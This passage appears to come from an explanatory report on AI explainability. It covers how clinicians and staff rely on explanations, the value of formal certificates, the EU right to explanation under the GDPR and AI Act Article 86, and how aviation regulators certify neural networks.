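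Clinicians may also ignore explanations. Naiseh and colleagues interviewed doctors and pharmacists who prescribe cancer drugs and found that some skipped explanations because they were too long, too complicated or irrelevant to the decision. Others looked at an explanation only to confirm what they already thought. The researchers and participants then proposed designs to interrupt these habits, such as showing an alternative recommendation or asking clinicians to confirm a decision before carrying it out.

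Rosenbacke and colleagues ended their search in March 2023, so it provides little evidence about the written explanations that current language models give doctors. One earlier study translated SHAP attributions into ordinary language for intensive-care staff and reported that their trust increased, but it did not clearly state how many people took part or how it measured trust.

This evidence counts against Ferrario and Loi's argument but does not refute it. A patient can't assume that a doctor will catch more mistakes just because the software gives explanations. The patient needs evidence about how that doctor uses that kind of explanation, including when the model is wrong.

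### How people might respond to a proof

A proof or certificate gives a more direct reason to monitor less. If a lender has proved that small errors in an applicant's data can't change a decision, its staff can stop checking decisions for that problem. They still need to check whether the model predicts repayment well and treats groups of applicants fairly, since the proof covers neither.

The experiments on explanations do not show whether staff would distinguish between the property a certificate covers and everything else. Haag compared feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals, none of which is a proof about a range of inputs. An experiment could show some users a certificate and measure separately how often they check the certified property and everything else. If the certificate made them check both less, it would have increased over-reliance even though it was correct.

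Afroogh and colleagues want the field to move from post hoc explanation towards verification and certification. They use "verification" to mean that experts test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, which is closer to a clinical trial than to a mathematical proof. Such testing would give users evidence about accuracy, which most formal proofs do not, but it would not cover every input.

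Users also depend on other people to interpret a formal certificate. A doctor could use medical knowledge to check a counter-explanation, but few doctors could check whether a robustness radius is large enough for their scanner. An engineer or regulator would have to decide what the certificate justifies.

### The right to an explanation in EU law

A rejected applicant, by contrast, needs an explanation to decide whether to challenge the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) summarises the court's February 2025 ruling on what the customer was entitled to know.

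Dun & Bradstreet had said that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court, the information the company provided suggested that the customer's credit was very good, although the assessment behind the refusal had found the opposite. The company argued that trade secret protection exempted it from disclosing more.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based solely on automated processing. A company that makes such a decision must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data in a way the person can understand. The company must do this even if its model is complicated, and sending a mathematical formula or describing every step of the calculation would not be enough.

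The ruling suggests that it may be enough to say to what extent different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The lender could tell the rejected loan applicant described earlier that the model would have accepted them if x2 had been 0.075 higher, and can confirm this by running the model once. Haag found no evidence that counterfactuals improve the decisions of people who receive AI advice, but counterfactuals may still help a rejected applicant decide what to challenge.

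Faithfulness is also a legal concern, because a plausible reason that played no part in the decision would not describe the procedure "actually applied". The applicant usually can't discover this, because they can't run the model. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had recommended disclosing the formula, the values assigned to the customer and a list of other scores, so that the customer could check the explanation. The Court of Justice did not require all of this. A company that says the information contains trade secrets must give it to a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see. National law cannot impose a general rule denying access to trade secrets.

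### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right leaves out many decisions that a person makes after considering an AI system's advice. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of these, giving people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the duty falls on the organisation using the system, not its developer. The right applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, and only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

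The date from which people can use this right is not entirely clear. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, a European Union law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus did not change Article 86, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date remained 2 August 2026. Article 86 has therefore formally applied since then.

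But the Omnibus postponed until 2 December 2027 the rules that classify these uses as high-risk. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, so it may have little practical effect before then. The amended Act will apply to high-risk systems already in use by that date only if their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In late 2026, a person rejected by a fully automated system therefore has a much firmer basis for demanding an explanation under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

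Regulators can also demand explanations for their own use. The Omnibus allows the EU's AI Office to order companies to explain the AI systems it supervises and provide access to them. Such an order may reveal more than a letter to an applicant, because the office can appoint technical experts and compare the explanation with the system.

### Formal methods as evidence in aviation

Aviation regulators had a way to accept proofs before they had to deal with machine learning. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, requires developers to show that the code meets its requirements. A 2011 supplement, DO-333, lets them use formal analysis instead of tests for some of this evidence. Developers must justify the method and its assumptions, and they still have to run tests on the actual hardware, where a proof about the source code may not hold.

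Neural networks fit DO-178C badly because the standard calls for developers to trace each part of the code to a requirement, and nobody can say which requirement a particular weight serves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has therefore developed "learning assurance", under which developers also provide evidence about the training data, the training process and how the finished model behaves on new inputs.

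In 2023, EASA and Collins Aerospace studied how formal methods could provide part of the evidence needed to certify neural networks for aircraft. They used a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft component, the same kind that Collins had already submitted to the verification competition. A proof that the network's estimates are stable doesn't show that its training data represented real aircraft, so the developer needs other evidence for that. The ACAS Xu networks, though popular with researchers, were an experimental replacement for the large tables in the collision-avoidance system and are not an example of a certified neural network.

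The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap distinguishes models that stop learning before use from models that keep learning in service. The distinction matters for proofs because any change to a network's weights can invalidate them. A proof can hold as long as the network and its operating conditions stay the same, but a network that learns during flights would need a new proof after each update or a separate safeguard that remains valid.

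The EU's AI Act leaves most of the detailed requirements for aircraft to aviation law. It requires the European Commission to take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when writing aviation rules for AI safety components, and the Omnibus made this provision apply from 27 July 2026. Those requirements include an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but not formal proof. A manufacturer can offer a proof as evidence for a property, but the regulator still has to decide whether that property, the inputs covered and the remaining tests are enough to let the aircraft fly.
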